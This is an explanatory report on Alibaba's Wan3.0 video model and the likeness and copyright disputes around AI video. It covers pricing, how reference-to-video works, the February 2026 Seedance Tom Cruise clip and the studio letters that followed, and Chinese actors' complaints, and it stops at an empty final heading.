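# Celebrity likeness and copyright questions around Alibaba's Wan3.0 video model

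## What is Wan3.0, and which rights can an AI video infringe?

Wan3.0 is an AI model that generates video with sound from text, images, audio, existing video or documents. The Chinese technology company Alibaba opened it to public testing on 6 August 2026 and launched it on 24 August. A user can give such a system a photograph of a person and get back a scene in which that person moves and talks, whether or not the person has agreed. The same technique works equally well on film characters that belong to someone else. These uses raise questions about copyright and about likeness, meaning the features by which people recognise someone, chiefly face, body and voice. The best-known AI clips of this kind, which showed the actor Tom Cruise and spread in February 2026, were made with a different model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

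### The release

Alibaba Cloud, the company's computing arm, announced the official launch of Wan3.0 on 24 August, according to *阿里视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线* (2026) by 第一财经, the Chinese financial news outlet known in English as Yicai. A Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Alibaba Launches AI Video Generation-Model Wan3.0 With Enhanced Capabilities*, reported Alibaba's statement that customers had been using the model since its 6 August beta for short dramas, films, advertising, tourism promotion and music videos. Several of these industries rely on recognisable faces.

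The main change in Wan3.0 is that it makes longer clips, from 2 to 30 seconds in a single pass. Its predecessor, Wan2.7, stopped at 15 seconds and had four separate components for text, images, references and editing, according to Manila Bulletin's *Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video and Wan2.7-Image* (2026). Wan3.0 combines these functions in one model. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *Wan3.0 Video Generation*, lists output at 480p, 720p or 1080p and 30 frames per second, with dialogue, music and sound effects included unless the user turns them off.

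A request can be a written prompt alone, or it can include up to 20 pieces of reference material, which can be pictures, video clips, sound recordings, a document or a web page. Of the new features, Alibaba advertised document input the most. When the beta opened, 第一财经's *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026) reported that the model accepts Word files, spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and Markdown files of up to 100 MB and 50 pages. One of Alibaba Cloud's sample requests turns an online encyclopaedia article about Wang Wei, a Tang dynasty poet, into an animation for first graders.

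Alibaba charges by the second of video. The dollar prices below come from The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn*, and the yuan prices for Chinese customers come from 第一财经. The last column is the dollar price per second multiplied by the length of the longest clip.

| Resolution | Dollars per second | Yuan per second | 30-second clip, in dollars |
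|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| 720p | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 1080p | 0.20 | 1.20 | 6.00 |

For comparison, the standard tier of Google's Veo 3.1 cost $0.40 per second at the time, but The Next Web reported that several models with better independent rankings than Wan2.7 were cheaper than Wan3.0 at 1080p. TechNode reported a 30% discount on selected platforms from 24 August to 23 September, which lowered the price in China to 0.84 yuan per second of 1080p video.

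Alibaba did not publish Wan3.0's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model produces. It had released earlier Wan models openly, but Wan2.2, from July 2025, was the last flagship video model it released this way. This matters for likeness and copyright because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, remove its filters, and keep using it even if the developer later regrets the release. With closed weights, every request for a Wan3.0 video goes through a service that Alibaba runs or licenses, and the service's operator can refuse it.

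Reports differ on how widely the model was available at launch. The Next Web described a staged release, with a beta by application on two of Alibaba's cloud platforms, a programming interface still rolling out and a members-only consumer site to follow. Chinese coverage described wider access. According to 文 (2026), in *阿里巴巴推出视频大模型Wan3.0*, users could try the model from 24 August on Alibaba's cloud platforms, on the Wan website and in the company's Qwen app, and four outside platforms, including Flova and Libtv, offered it from the same day. The accounts could both be right if Alibaba moved faster in China than abroad. The outside platforms also matter because they add another company between the person who writes a prompt and the company that trained the model.

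Alibaba says that Wan3.0 keeps a character's appearance steady for the whole clip and renders faces with synchronised small expressions. That steadiness would make a copy of a real person convincing, but eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* (2026) noted at launch that nobody had independently verified these abilities. 第一财经 also reported that sound quality and the accuracy of written text still had room to improve.

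### How a known face or character gets into a video

A user can get a face or character into a video by naming or describing it in the prompt, if the model learned it in training, or by supplying it as a reference.

The first route begins in training, long before anyone uses the model. Developers train video generators on very large collections of images and clips, each with a text description. The usual method, called diffusion, adds random noise to a clip and trains the model to remove it, using the description as a guide. The training program compares the result with the original clip and adjusts the model's weights to bring the next result closer. After enough rounds, the model can start with pure noise and a new description and produce a video that nobody filmed. If many training clips show the same face and their descriptions contain the same name, the model learns to connect the two,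 just as it can connect a superhero's name with a costume. The weights don't store films as files, although models of this type can sometimes reproduce particular training images quite closely.

From then on, typing a character's name may be enough to generate the character. Sometimes a description of the costume, colours and powers works without the name, because it fits only one character.

It is hard to tell from outside which names Wan3.0 responds to. Alibaba Cloud's guide describes the model's inputs and outputs but not the footage used to train it. *Wan 3.0 有了自己的镜头美学* (2026), a review published by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) on the first day of the beta, contains a small example that concerns style rather than a character. The reviewer asked for an original Japanese-style animation about a schoolgirl running for her last train, with the dynamic camera language of *Your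 Name*, *Suzume* and *A Place Further than the Universe*. Such a request can only have its full effect if the model learned to associate something with those titles during training. The reviewer thought highly of the model's handling of style, but without a second clip made from the same prompt minus the titles, we can't tell how much they contributed.

The second route is reference-to-video, in which the user supplies an image, a clip or a voice and the model keeps that person, object or style in the new video. In Wan3.0, the user uploads a photograph and refers to it in the prompt as "Image 1". Software converts the photograph into numbers, and the model generates a scene consistent with them. The prompt does not need to name the person, and the training data does not need to have included them. A private individual with one clear photograph online is therefore as exposed to this method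 as a film star, whereas the name route mostly affects people and characters who are already famous.

Wan3.0 can take a person's face and voice from separate files. Earlier Wan models could copy a character's appearance from an image or a video but needed a video to copy a voice, according to Alibaba Cloud's documentation, *Reference-to-video*, last updated in March 2026. Wan3.0 can also use a sound recording on its own. One of Alibaba Cloud's sample prompts replaces a woman in an existing clip with a man from a photograph, who speaks new lines in a voice from a third file.

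A company that wants to prevent misuse needs different defences for the two routes. A prompt filter can catch an actor's name, but when the prompt refers only to "Image 1", the service has to examine the upload. The routes also differ in who supplied the protected material. Naming an actor works because of the training data the developer chose, whereas a user who uploads a reference supplies the face, and the developer supplies a tool that works with any face.

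### Copyright and likeness

Copyright gives the author of a creative work, or whoever has acquired the right from the author, control over copying, adapting and publicly showing it. It covers films, scripts, drawings, photographs and music, and can cover a character distinctive enough to be recognisable apart from any single film. It does not cover ideas, genres or styles. Anyone can use the idea of a flying hero in a cape, but a studio may own a particular hero with a specific emblem, costume and history. Anyone can also use the camera language in ifanr's request, at least as long as the result does not reproduce actual shots or characters. Owners can sell or license copyright, and it expires after a fixed term.

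Copyright does not cover an actor's face, because nobody authored it, but other rights protect a person's likeness. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's name and likeness. Chinese civil law has a portrait right, which covers the making and use of a person's recognisable image. These rights initially belong to the person shown. A film company may hold a licence to use an actor's image in a given production, but owning the film does not give it ownership of the actor's face.

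A publicity still from a superhero film can involve both copyright and likeness rights. The studio owns the film and usually the character, and the actor has rights in their own face. If someone makes an AI video of the hero with an invented face, the studio may have a complaint, but the actor probably does not. If the video instead shows the actor in ordinary clothes recommending a brand of coffee, the actor has a complaint, but the studio owns nothing in the video. If the video shows the actor's face in the hero's costume, both may object, and permission from one does not bind the other.

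People tend to forget that photographs and recordings have their own copyright owners. The copyright in a portrait of an actor normally belongs to the photographer or an agency, so an actor can object to the use of their face without owning the copyright in the picture that somebody uploaded. Similarly, the owner of a sound recording may not be the person whose voice is on it.

This division also explains why two organisations tend to appear in American disputes about AI video. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major film studios, speaks mainly for copyright owners. SAG-AFTRA is the union of screen actors and other performers, whose faces and voices are at stake. The two groups' interests overlap when a clip shows a star in a famous role, but they can conflict, for instance when a studio wants to use a digital copy of a performer.

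### A six-dollar example

In a hypothetical case, a user uploads a photograph of a famous actor and asks Wan3.0 for a 30-second 1080p scene in which the actor fights alongside a studio's superhero. The user has no permission from anyone. The example does not assume that Wan3.0 would carry out the request.

A 30-second video costs $6 at the list price of $0.20 per second. In China it would cost 36 yuan, or 25.20 yuan during the launch discount. The new scene can run the full 30 seconds because the upload is a photograph. A film clip would count toward Alibaba Cloud's 30-second limit on input and output video combined. The request uses both routes, since the actor comes from the upload and the superhero from the prompt, provided that the model learned in training what the superhero looks like.

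One short clip then raises several questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others:

- Did Alibaba train Wan3.0 on the studio's films, and if so, did it need the studio's permission? This question exists before the user types anything, and it would remain if the user deleted the clip unseen.
- Is the superhero in the clip close enough to the studio's character to count as a copy? If it is, the responsibility might fall on the user who asked for it, on Alibaba, or on an outside platform that passed the request along.
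- May the user put the actor's face into a scene that the actor never played? It may make a difference whether the user keeps the clip private, posts it as a joke or sells something with it.
- Whose voice comes out of the actor's mouth? Wan3.0 adds sound by default, so the actor may speak even though the user supplied no recording. The voice could resemble the actor's own, or it could be a stranger's, and the actor might object to either.

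## What did reports on the launch say about likeness and copyright, and have rights holders responded?

Reuters, The Next Web and eWeek covered the launch of Wan3.0 without mentioning likeness or copyright. They wrote about what the model costs, how long its clips are, which files it accepts and how it fits into Alibaba's spending on AI.

### English-language reports

The timing of the launch partly explains this focus. Alibaba had announced a share sale of about $10 billion the day before, the largest follow-on offering of new shares ever by a Hong Kong-listed company, and a week earlier it had reported a 75% fall in quarterly profit. About half of the Reuters story, as Deccan Chronicle published it, was about these events. The story's information about the model came from an Alibaba Cloud post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform.

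The Next Web wrote more about likely customers, arguing that document input makes the product better suited to marketing departments and corporate communications teams than to filmmakers. It also listed simulation training for self-driving vehicles and robots among Alibaba's intended uses. eWeek likewise expected marketing, communications and training teams to benefit most. Journalists who expect companies to turn sales slides into videos have little reason to ask about film stars. But Alibaba also named short dramas, films and music videos as uses, and it is hard to discuss those without asking whose face appears on screen.

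The three articles contain no answer from Alibaba on whether it trained Wan3.0 on studio films or what happens when someone uploads a photograph of a celebrity. None of them quotes an Alibaba employee in an interview or mentions a request for comment, so there is no sign that the company refused to answer.

The three articles are also not fully independent, since eWeek drew on Reuters and The Next Web, and all three relied on Alibaba for their descriptions of what the model does. *Alibaba's Wan3.0 generates AI videos up to 30 seconds long* (2026), a short item on the aggregator gen-ai.news, used a picture from the technology site The Decoder and covered the same topics of clip length, file formats and price. In Thailand, RYT9's *อาลีบาบาเปิดตัวโมเดล AI Wan3.0 สร้างวิดีโอ 30 วิฯ จากเอกสาร* repeated the claims from the WeChat post that afternoon.

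TechNode came closest to linking the Wan3.0 launch to the film studios' copyright dispute with ByteDance. Its 19 August article, *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), reported that ByteDance had added safeguards to Seedance after the dispute. TechNode's brief on the Wan3.0 launch, less than a week later, did not connect the two. The brief reported that Alibaba Cloud had kept improving the model's instruction following, consistency across shots and sound quality, but it listed no new limits on real faces or film characters.

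### Chinese reports

The Chinese launch-day items are even closer to Alibaba's own wording. Yicai (第一财经) published its item at 11:08 on 24 August. Six minutes later the newspaper National Business Daily published nearly the same sentence, and the business magazine Caijing ran it that afternoon, crediting another news outlet, Jiemian. All three list the same four improvements in the same order: clip length, all-purpose creation, use of references and faithfulness to the real world. Because they repeat one announcement, they add no evidence beyond it, and the announcement did not address rights.

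Two longer Chinese items discuss faces. On the first evening of the beta, the technology site DoNews reported that Wan3.0 draws people in finer detail, conveys emotion better, and can consistently reproduce characters, props, scenes and styles from reference material. According to a notice under the item, an AI model wrote the text automatically, so it is probably best to treat it as a restatement of Alibaba's claims.

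The other item, by 文, cited unnamed businesses that had tested the model and called it stable, realistic and rich in texture. One of their examples was a car chase in which the people, vehicles and surroundings stay consistent for 30 seconds, from the characters getting into the car to a final explosion. Another clip showed a girl with reflections in her eyes, separate strands of hair, moving white gauze and light on water, without the plastic-looking skin common in AI video.

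Both items used the slogan 千人千面 ("a thousand people, a thousand faces"), meaning that the fictional people Wan3.0 generates look like individuals instead of variations on one generic face. The slogan is a claim about realism, and neither item described a test with a known person. The Chinese reports presented copying characters from reference pictures as a convenience for producers and did not discuss whether the people pictured had agreed.

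### The comparison with the Tom Cruise videos

English-language searches found no article that compares Wan3.0 with the Tom Cruise videos or reports that the model produced similar ones. These searches would miss a comparison published only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

Readers could easily link Alibaba to the Cruise clips by mistake, because articles about AI video tend to cover several Chinese models at once. For example, *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI before the Wan3.0 release, compares Seedance 2.0 with HappyHorse-1.0, a separate video model from Alibaba. It cites rankings by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which HappyHorse led in three of four categories and Seedance led in the fourth, making video with synchronised sound from an image. The same article discusses an AI clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt that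 prompted demands from six Hollywood studios, and attributes it to Seedance.

A report that Wan3.0 had produced an infringing clip would need to identify the clip and the person or character in it, and give some reason to think that Wan3.0 was the tool used, such as the user's own account or a test by the reporter.

In early 2025, 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* covered the misuse of an older Alibaba model, Wan 2.1. Within about 24 hours of its open release, hobbyists had adopted the model and shared dozens of short pornographic videos made with it. A community dedicated to making sexual images of real people without their consent also reacted to the release. The episode shows how quickly misuse of an Alibaba model can become news, but because Wan 2.1 was open, its misuse is not evidence about what the closed Wan3.0 will produce.

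*Cinematic Sovereignty*, a think tank commentary from Asia Society on Seedance and its rivals, predates Wan3.0, but its arguments might also apply to Alibaba. It asks whether disregard for intellectual property is particular to ByteDance and other Chinese AI companies, or whether AI companies everywhere do this to attract attention at a launch, and leaves the question open. It also predicts that the open release of models will speed up the decline in Hollywood's share of the world's attention. Alibaba, however, kept Wan3.0's weights closed.

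*Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* (Ang, 2026), an October feature in Fortune, lists HappyHorse among Asia's major video models and gives looser copyright rules as one reason AI video is growing there. Ian Dixon, a media scholar at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Ang that China has no laws to stop people from making films with AI. He may be right about AI filmmaking in general, but a country can allow it and still let actors object to the use of their faces.

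### Responses from rights holders

As of early December 2026, general searches in English had also found no lawsuit, published letter or public statement by a rights holder about Wan3.0. The searches did not systematically cover announcements by studios, unions, talent agencies, or Japanese and Chinese rights groups.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 caused a large public dispute in February. Within days of its release, Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. The MPA then sent its own, the first it had sent to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Japan's Cabinet Office also protested, as Asia Business Daily's *Tom Cruise And Brad Pitt’s Rooftop Brawl* reported. If Wan3.0 had caused a reaction on that scale, the English-language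 press would very likely have reported it in the three months after the launch.

The lack of complaints is much weaker evidence about the model itself. Studios and actors complain about videos they have seen, and Wan3.0 videos may have escaped their attention for several reasons. Alibaba's filters may stop people from making celebrity clips. Access outside China was limited at first, so fewer people in the United States could try. Or users may have made such clips without any of them spreading widely. The lack of complaints fits each explanation equally well, so it doesn't show whether Wan3.0 will copy an actor's face.

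Rights holders may also have complained privately. A cease-and-desist letter stays private unless the sender or recipient releases it, and companies often negotiate before either side talks to the press. Rights holders also still have time to sue, since US copyright law generally allows three years to bring a claim, and studios have already sued another Chinese video company, MiniMax. Their public silence does not imply permission, especially since the MPA had only just reached its agreement with ByteDance when Wan3.0 came out.

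At least one filmmaker has worked publicly with Alibaba. On 21 September the Chinese director Lu Chuan presented an AI short, *历史·现场* (roughly "History, On the Scene"), at the company's annual Apsara cloud computing conference. 杨 (2026), in *导演陆川携阿里AI短片亮相云栖大会*, described it as Lu's first extensive use of AI to create cinema-quality images and as a joint creation with Alibaba's video generation model. Lu also founded an entertainment technology company, so this was not a neutral test. His use of the model also does not show whether actors or studios agreed to the use of their faces or films.

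### Chinese actors' complaints

Chinese actors objected to AI copies of themselves in the autumn of 2026, but the best-documented case was not against Alibaba. Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse*, writes that the actress Zhao Liying reportedly sued over AI-generated short dramas on the app Hongguo. Social media users had posted scenes with faces and voices that resembled hers. The defendants are an individual surnamed Shi, a subsidiary associated with Hongguo, and Beijing Douyin Information Service, which belongs to ByteDance. A Beijing district court had scheduled a hearing for 10 November. Li names five more actors in similar disputes over short dramas: Yi Yangqianxi, Yang Zi, Xiao Zhan, Deng Wei and Cheng Yi.

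Zhao's choice of defendants suggests another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Alibaba's absence from such cases. Viewers can see which app shows a drama but usually can't see which model generated it, so an actor who finds a copy of their face will likely start with the app and the uploader. Actors also have a lot of material to search. More than 120,000 short dramas came out in China in the first quarter of 2026, and AI generated over 95% of them, according to Chinese state media figures cited by Ang. Those dramas predate Wan3.0, but Alibaba says that short-drama producers have used the model since August. Some of the disputed videos since then could have come from Wan3.0 without any complaint naming it, though there is no evidence that any did.

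Newer techniques make tracing harder still. In November, the studio representing the actor Peng Yuchang objected to a video with a character who looked and sounded like him, alleging that somebody had used his features without permission in AI training and "face blending". *AI face blending makes it harder to trace unauthorized use, expert warns* (Jiang, 2026) contrasts this with the older method of face swapping, in which software lines up two faces and places the texture of one over the other, so there is an identifiable source picture. In face blending, software first converts each of several faces into a list of numbers that describe features such as nose shape and the distance between eyebrows and eyes. It then takes a weighted average, for example 60% of one actor's numbers and 40% of another's, and a generator draws a new face from the result.

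The new face may strongly remind viewers of Peng without matching any photograph of him. His studio would then have to show that his features were blended into the face before it could establish whose software blended them. The studio's statement called on "those responsible" to stop.

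## What happened when AI videos of Tom Cruise spread in February 2026?

In February 2026 the Irish film director Ruairí Robinson posted a 15-second video on X showing Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a crumbling rooftop. He wrote that he had made it with a two-line prompt in Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's new video model. Neither actor took part. Over the next ten days the actors' union, five Hollywood studios and the studios' trade body complained about Seedance, although most of the formal demands concerned film characters rather than Cruise's and Pitt's faces.

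### The clip and its audience

Robinson posted the video shortly before Seedance 2.0's official launch. Information Age (2026), an Australian technology magazine, reproduced the post with the date 11 February, while Kotaku (2026) gives 10 February, probably because of time zones. According to Screen Daily, ByteDance launched the model on 12 February through its Dreamina platform and its AI assistant Doubao. Some people had access earlier. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026) reproduced a 9 February post containing a Seedance 2.0 imitation of the animated series *Arcane*, and ByteDance later said the disputed clips came from a limited pre-launch test.

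Most early users were in China. Information Age reported that people could use the model in ByteDance's video editor only with an account on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, though developers abroad could perhaps access it through other companies. None of these reports explains how Robinson was able to use the model.

The clip had over 1.2 million views on X on 12 February, according to TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video*. IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt* reported 1.3 million within 48 hours of 11 February. Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026) reported more than 5 million by 16 February but did not name a platform, so its figure may include views of copies on other sites.

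Robinson's second video added AI-generated dialogue between the two stars, so it imitated their voices as well as their faces. At first it drew a larger audience than the rooftop fight, with more than 3 million views to the fight's 1.4 million, according to Gettysburg Connection, a local news site. The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) describes later videos by Robinson in which Cruise and Pitt battle a robot and Pitt fights a sword-wielding "zombie ninja".

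### Did a text prompt alone produce the fight?

Much of the alarm came from Robinson's statement that two lines of text had been enough, which The New York Times repeated as fact on 16 February. Around that time, Aron Peterson, a software developer and writer who has worked in film production and visual effects, began looking for another explanation, though Kotaku's summary of his blog post gives no date.

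Peterson wrote that he found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same fight within seconds of going to Seedance's website. ByteDance had used that footage in a different demonstration, with a prompt for an anime-style scene. He put the two videos side by side on YouTube and asked whether Robinson's input had really been just two lines of text, or had also included the stunt footage and pictures of the actors' faces. He also suspected that somebody had generated a separate clip for each camera angle and then joined them.

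The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked* found the side-by-side video convincing but could not find the original footage on Seedance's site, where the links to more examples led to error pages. No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* contradicts both men's accounts, reporting that the clip came from a Chinese company before Robinson posted it and did not consist of faces pasted onto stuntmen.

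Two of Peterson's arguments are weak. He pointed out that AI generators are bad at shaky, handheld camera movement, but a new model may be better at it. He also noticed that none of the punches land, which is how stunt performers avoid hurting each other. But a model trained on filmed fights would probably produce punches that miss too, because its training data would include thousands of them.

The matching choreography is much harder to dismiss. Two fights created separately would be very unlikely to follow the same sequence of moves, so if the match is as close as Peterson says, whoever made the clip almost certainly gave Seedance the stunt footage as a reference. Neither Kotaku nor The A.V. Club reported an answer from Robinson or ByteDance. Robinson's post is therefore the only support for the text-only claim, and there is decent evidence against that claim.

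Kotaku went further and concluded that the video was probably just existing footage with the faces and background replaced. That may understate how much the model generated. Seedance can use an uploaded video as a guide for new footage, and the result can still have AI-generated faces, lighting and scenery. Cruise and Pitt have the same grievance either way, but the difference matters more for prevention, because a filter on names does not catch an uploaded picture.

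### The first complaints

Rhett Reese, a screenwriter of the *Deadpool* films, replied to Robinson's post: "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." He told The New York Times that he could see people all over the industry losing jobs to the technology. That fear would apply equally to a video of a fight between two invented actors. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on *Rick and Morty*, was less worried. She told the newspaper that she had seen nothing good from Seedance yet and called such services "averaging machines" at best.

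The MPA responded next, with a first statement that its website dates to Thursday 12 February, the day of the launch (Motion Picture Association, 2026). Press accounts disagree on the day, with Information Age placing it on a Friday, perhaps because it was already Friday in Australia. Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman and chief executive, accused Seedance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day. He also said the service lacked meaningful safeguards, but did not mention actors or their faces.

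SAG-AFTRA condemned the Seedance 2.0 videos on 13 February. The union said it stood with the studios, and it also objected to "the unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses", as quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. The same day, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that includes SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild of America, urged authorities to use every legal tool against what it called wholesale theft.

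Disney also sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter that Friday. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Disney's outside lawyer, David Singer, accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of Disney characters and treating them like free clip art. Disney objected to the model's training, the videos and ByteDance's commercial gain from both.

Disney had reason to think a letter would work. In September 2025 it had written to Character.AI, a chatbot company, which then changed how it used Disney's characters. After a letter to Google in December, Google reportedly removed dozens of AI videos. Disney was also licensing its characters, which it accused ByteDance of taking. It had agreed to let users of OpenAI's video service Sora generate more than 200 of them, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

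Paramount followed with a letter on 14 February that covered both Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. TheWrap reported that the studio objected to the use of its works in training and to their appearance in the models' output.

Japan's government reacted to anime videos rather than those of Cruise and Pitt. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) reported on 16 February that the government had opened an investigation into possible copyright infringement involving anime characters. Digital Watch's *Chinese AI video tool unsettles Hollywood* also linked the inquiry to AI anime clips that had spread online.

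### ByteDance's replies and the second round of letters

ByteDance gave its first detailed answer in the BBC's *Hollywood studios take aim at 'ultra-realistic' AI video tool* (2026), which a Fijian broadcaster republished on 14 February. The company said the clips came from the limited test before the launch and that it had already suspended the option to upload images of real people. It also promised policies and monitoring to deal with further risks.

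The point about testing fits the Cruise clip, which Robinson posted before 12 February, but it does not address the complaints about videos that people made after the launch. The suspension of uploads does nothing about faces the model learned in training. It would not have stopped Robinson if he really used only text, though it might have if Peterson is right about the face references.

ByteDance sent a second statement to several news organisations between 15 and 16 February. It said that it respected intellectual property, had "heard the concerns" and was strengthening its safeguards to prevent "unauthorized use of intellectual property and likeness by users". The statement gave no details of the new measures, and ByteDance did not answer Information Age's question about whether it had trained the model on copyrighted material. According to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance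 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026), the safeguards would block both famous characters and celebrity deepfakes.

The words "by users" suggested that the people typing the prompts were to blame. Warner Bros. Discovery rejected this on 17 February. TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, 'Game of Thrones'* quotes a letter from Wayne Smith, a senior lawyer at the studio, saying that users were "merely building on the foundation of infringement already laid by ByteDance". Smith argued that Seedance's designers had deliberately "pre-loaded" it with the studio's characters.

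Smith addressed the letter to John Rogovin, ByteDance's global general counsel, who had once held the same position at Warner Bros. He told Rogovin that ByteDance was infringing the properties Rogovin had spent years protecting. Warner Bros. also said that AI companies follow a pattern of infringing copyright first to attract attention, then adding safeguards once lawyers write to them.

Netflix set the shortest deadline, giving ByteDance three days to respond and threatening to sue immediately, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit*. It wanted ByteDance to add guardrails, remove Netflix's works from the training data, report the infringements so far and end access through third parties. Warner Bros. asked ByteDance to identify the datasets it had used and to stop users from sharing infringing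 videos. Sony sent its letter on Wednesday 18 February.

### The MPA's letter of 20 February

Two days later the MPA sent a cease-and-desist letter on behalf of its members. Davies reports in the Los Angeles Times article *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'* that much of the letter was a reply to ByteDance's remark about users. The MPA called infringement a "feature, not a bug" of Seedance because it believed that ByteDance had built and released a product whose normal operation included copying.

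The MPA wrote that ByteDance had trained the model on the studios' works without consent, that this was a necessary first step toward infringing videos, and that ByteDance had then released the service without guardrails. It also accused ByteDance of reproducing and distributing infringing content "by its own conduct". The association therefore saw ByteDance as an infringer in its own right, not merely as the supplier of a tool that others misused, though a court might not agree.

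The MPA relied on social media for evidence. In a statement quoted by Axios, it said that platforms were full of videos "publicly attributed to Seedance" with copies of the studios' characters, only a week after ByteDance began releasing the model. Such attributions usually come from the people who post the clips. They are probably right about which model they used, but they may leave out what else they fed into it, as the argument over Robinson's two-line prompt shows.

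That omission affects the claim about training, because a recognisable Spider-Man made from text alone means that the model learned his appearance in training, while one made from an uploaded picture is poor evidence of what ByteDance trained it on. Even a clip made from text alone doesn't show whether the model learned from complete films, trailers, posters or fan videos. The clips make it likely that images of the studios' characters were in the training data, but they don't show that ByteDance used pirated copies of films.

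ByteDance's account and the MPA's complaint about guardrails can both be true. Blocking uploads of real people's photographs protects actors and private individuals, but it does not stop the service from copying MPA members' characters, such as Darth Vader and SpongeBob.

Axios reported that the letter included examples based on some of the members' best-known works. Neither Axios nor Davies lists the characters in those examples, so the letters from individual studios show more clearly what Hollywood objected to.

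The MPA gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing which specific steps it had taken, because "general statements" were no longer enough. It also wanted ByteDance to delete the studios' works from Seedance's training dataset, according to a summary of Variety's report in Ground News' *Motion Picture Association Pushes ByteDance to Curb Seedance 2.0 AI Infringement*. Deleting files from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on them, so ByteDance would have to retrain the model for the deletion to affect its videos.

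The MPA had never sent such a letter to a major AI company. When OpenAI's Sora 2 caused similar trouble in October 2025, Rivkin issued a public statement demanding "immediate and decisive action", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control. Individual studios had filed their own lawsuits, as Disney and NBCUniversal did against the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. The MPA called its Seedance letter a collective response from the industry. Going by Axios' list, all of its seven members except Universal and Amazon's studio had already written to ByteDance themselves.

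### Whose faces and whose characters?

News stories often treated these complaints as one protest against the Cruise video. Davies, for instance, wrote that SAG-AFTRA and the MPA were among the first to speak out because of the clip's realism and its unauthorised use of the actors' likenesses. That describes the union's statement well, but Rivkin's statement concerned only copyrighted works. The table separates likeness from copyright, based on what journalists quoted or described from each document.

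| Complaint | Date | Actors' faces and voices | Studios' works and characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPA statement | 12 February | No mention | US copyrighted works in general |
| SAG-AFTRA statement | 13 February | Members' voices and likenesses | Support for the studios |
| Human Artistry Campaign | 13 February | "Personal autonomy", in a social media post | "Wholesale theft" of creative work |
| Disney letter | 13 February | None reported | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu, Peter Griffin |
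| Paramount letter | 14 February | None reported | *South Park*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Star Trek*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, *The Godfather*, *Dora the Explorer*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender* |
| Warner Bros. letter | 17 February | None reported | Superman, Batman, characters from *Game of Thrones* |
| Netflix letter | By 20 February | None reported | *Stranger Things* and other titles |
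| Sony letter | 18 February | None reported | Sony's works in general |
| MPA letter | 20 February | None reported | Members' best-known characters |

The rooftop fight that set off the dispute doesn't fit the right-hand column, because it gave the actors a much better complaint than it gave any studio. Journalists described it as showing two famous men in a setting from no particular film, with neither playing a known character. Paramount makes the *Mission: Impossible* films in which Cruise stars, but that series isn't among the properties TheWrap listed from the studio's letter.

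Cruise and Pitt did not publicly object to the video. Sharma wrote in Variety India's *Why the Tom Cruise vs. Brad Pitt 'Fight' Video Has Hollywood Worried* that neither had commented. Entertainment Weekly had asked their representatives for comment, and none of the February coverage quotes a reply. They may have preferred to leave the matter to their union, or their lawyers may have written to ByteDance privately.

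SAG-AFTRA had limited ways to help them. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, told The New York Times that no company bound by the union's contracts could have produced the fight without the "specific, informed consent" of both men. Those contracts bind the studios and streaming services that signed them, but not ByteDance, so the union had to appeal to the law and to public opinion.

Some other Seedance clips involved both likeness rights and copyright. TheWrap illustrated its report on the union with an AI version of Elijah Wood as Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, and Information Age mentioned one of Bryan Cranston as Walter White in *Breaking Bad*. Another clip showed two real people, the rappers Kendrick Lamar and Drake, making peace on *The Tonight Show*. The BBC reported a version of *Friends* with otters instead of the cast, which presumably didn't show the actors' faces.

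Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor at the University of Sydney who co-directs its centre for AI governance, told Information Age that the videos were perhaps too short to infringe copyright in a plot, but that characters such as Spider-Man and Mario come from underlying artistic works. She was more concerned about the personal and emotional harm to identifiable people, including people who are not famous. Hardly any of the letters to ByteDance addressed this harm, since the companies that sent them own characters.

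### After February

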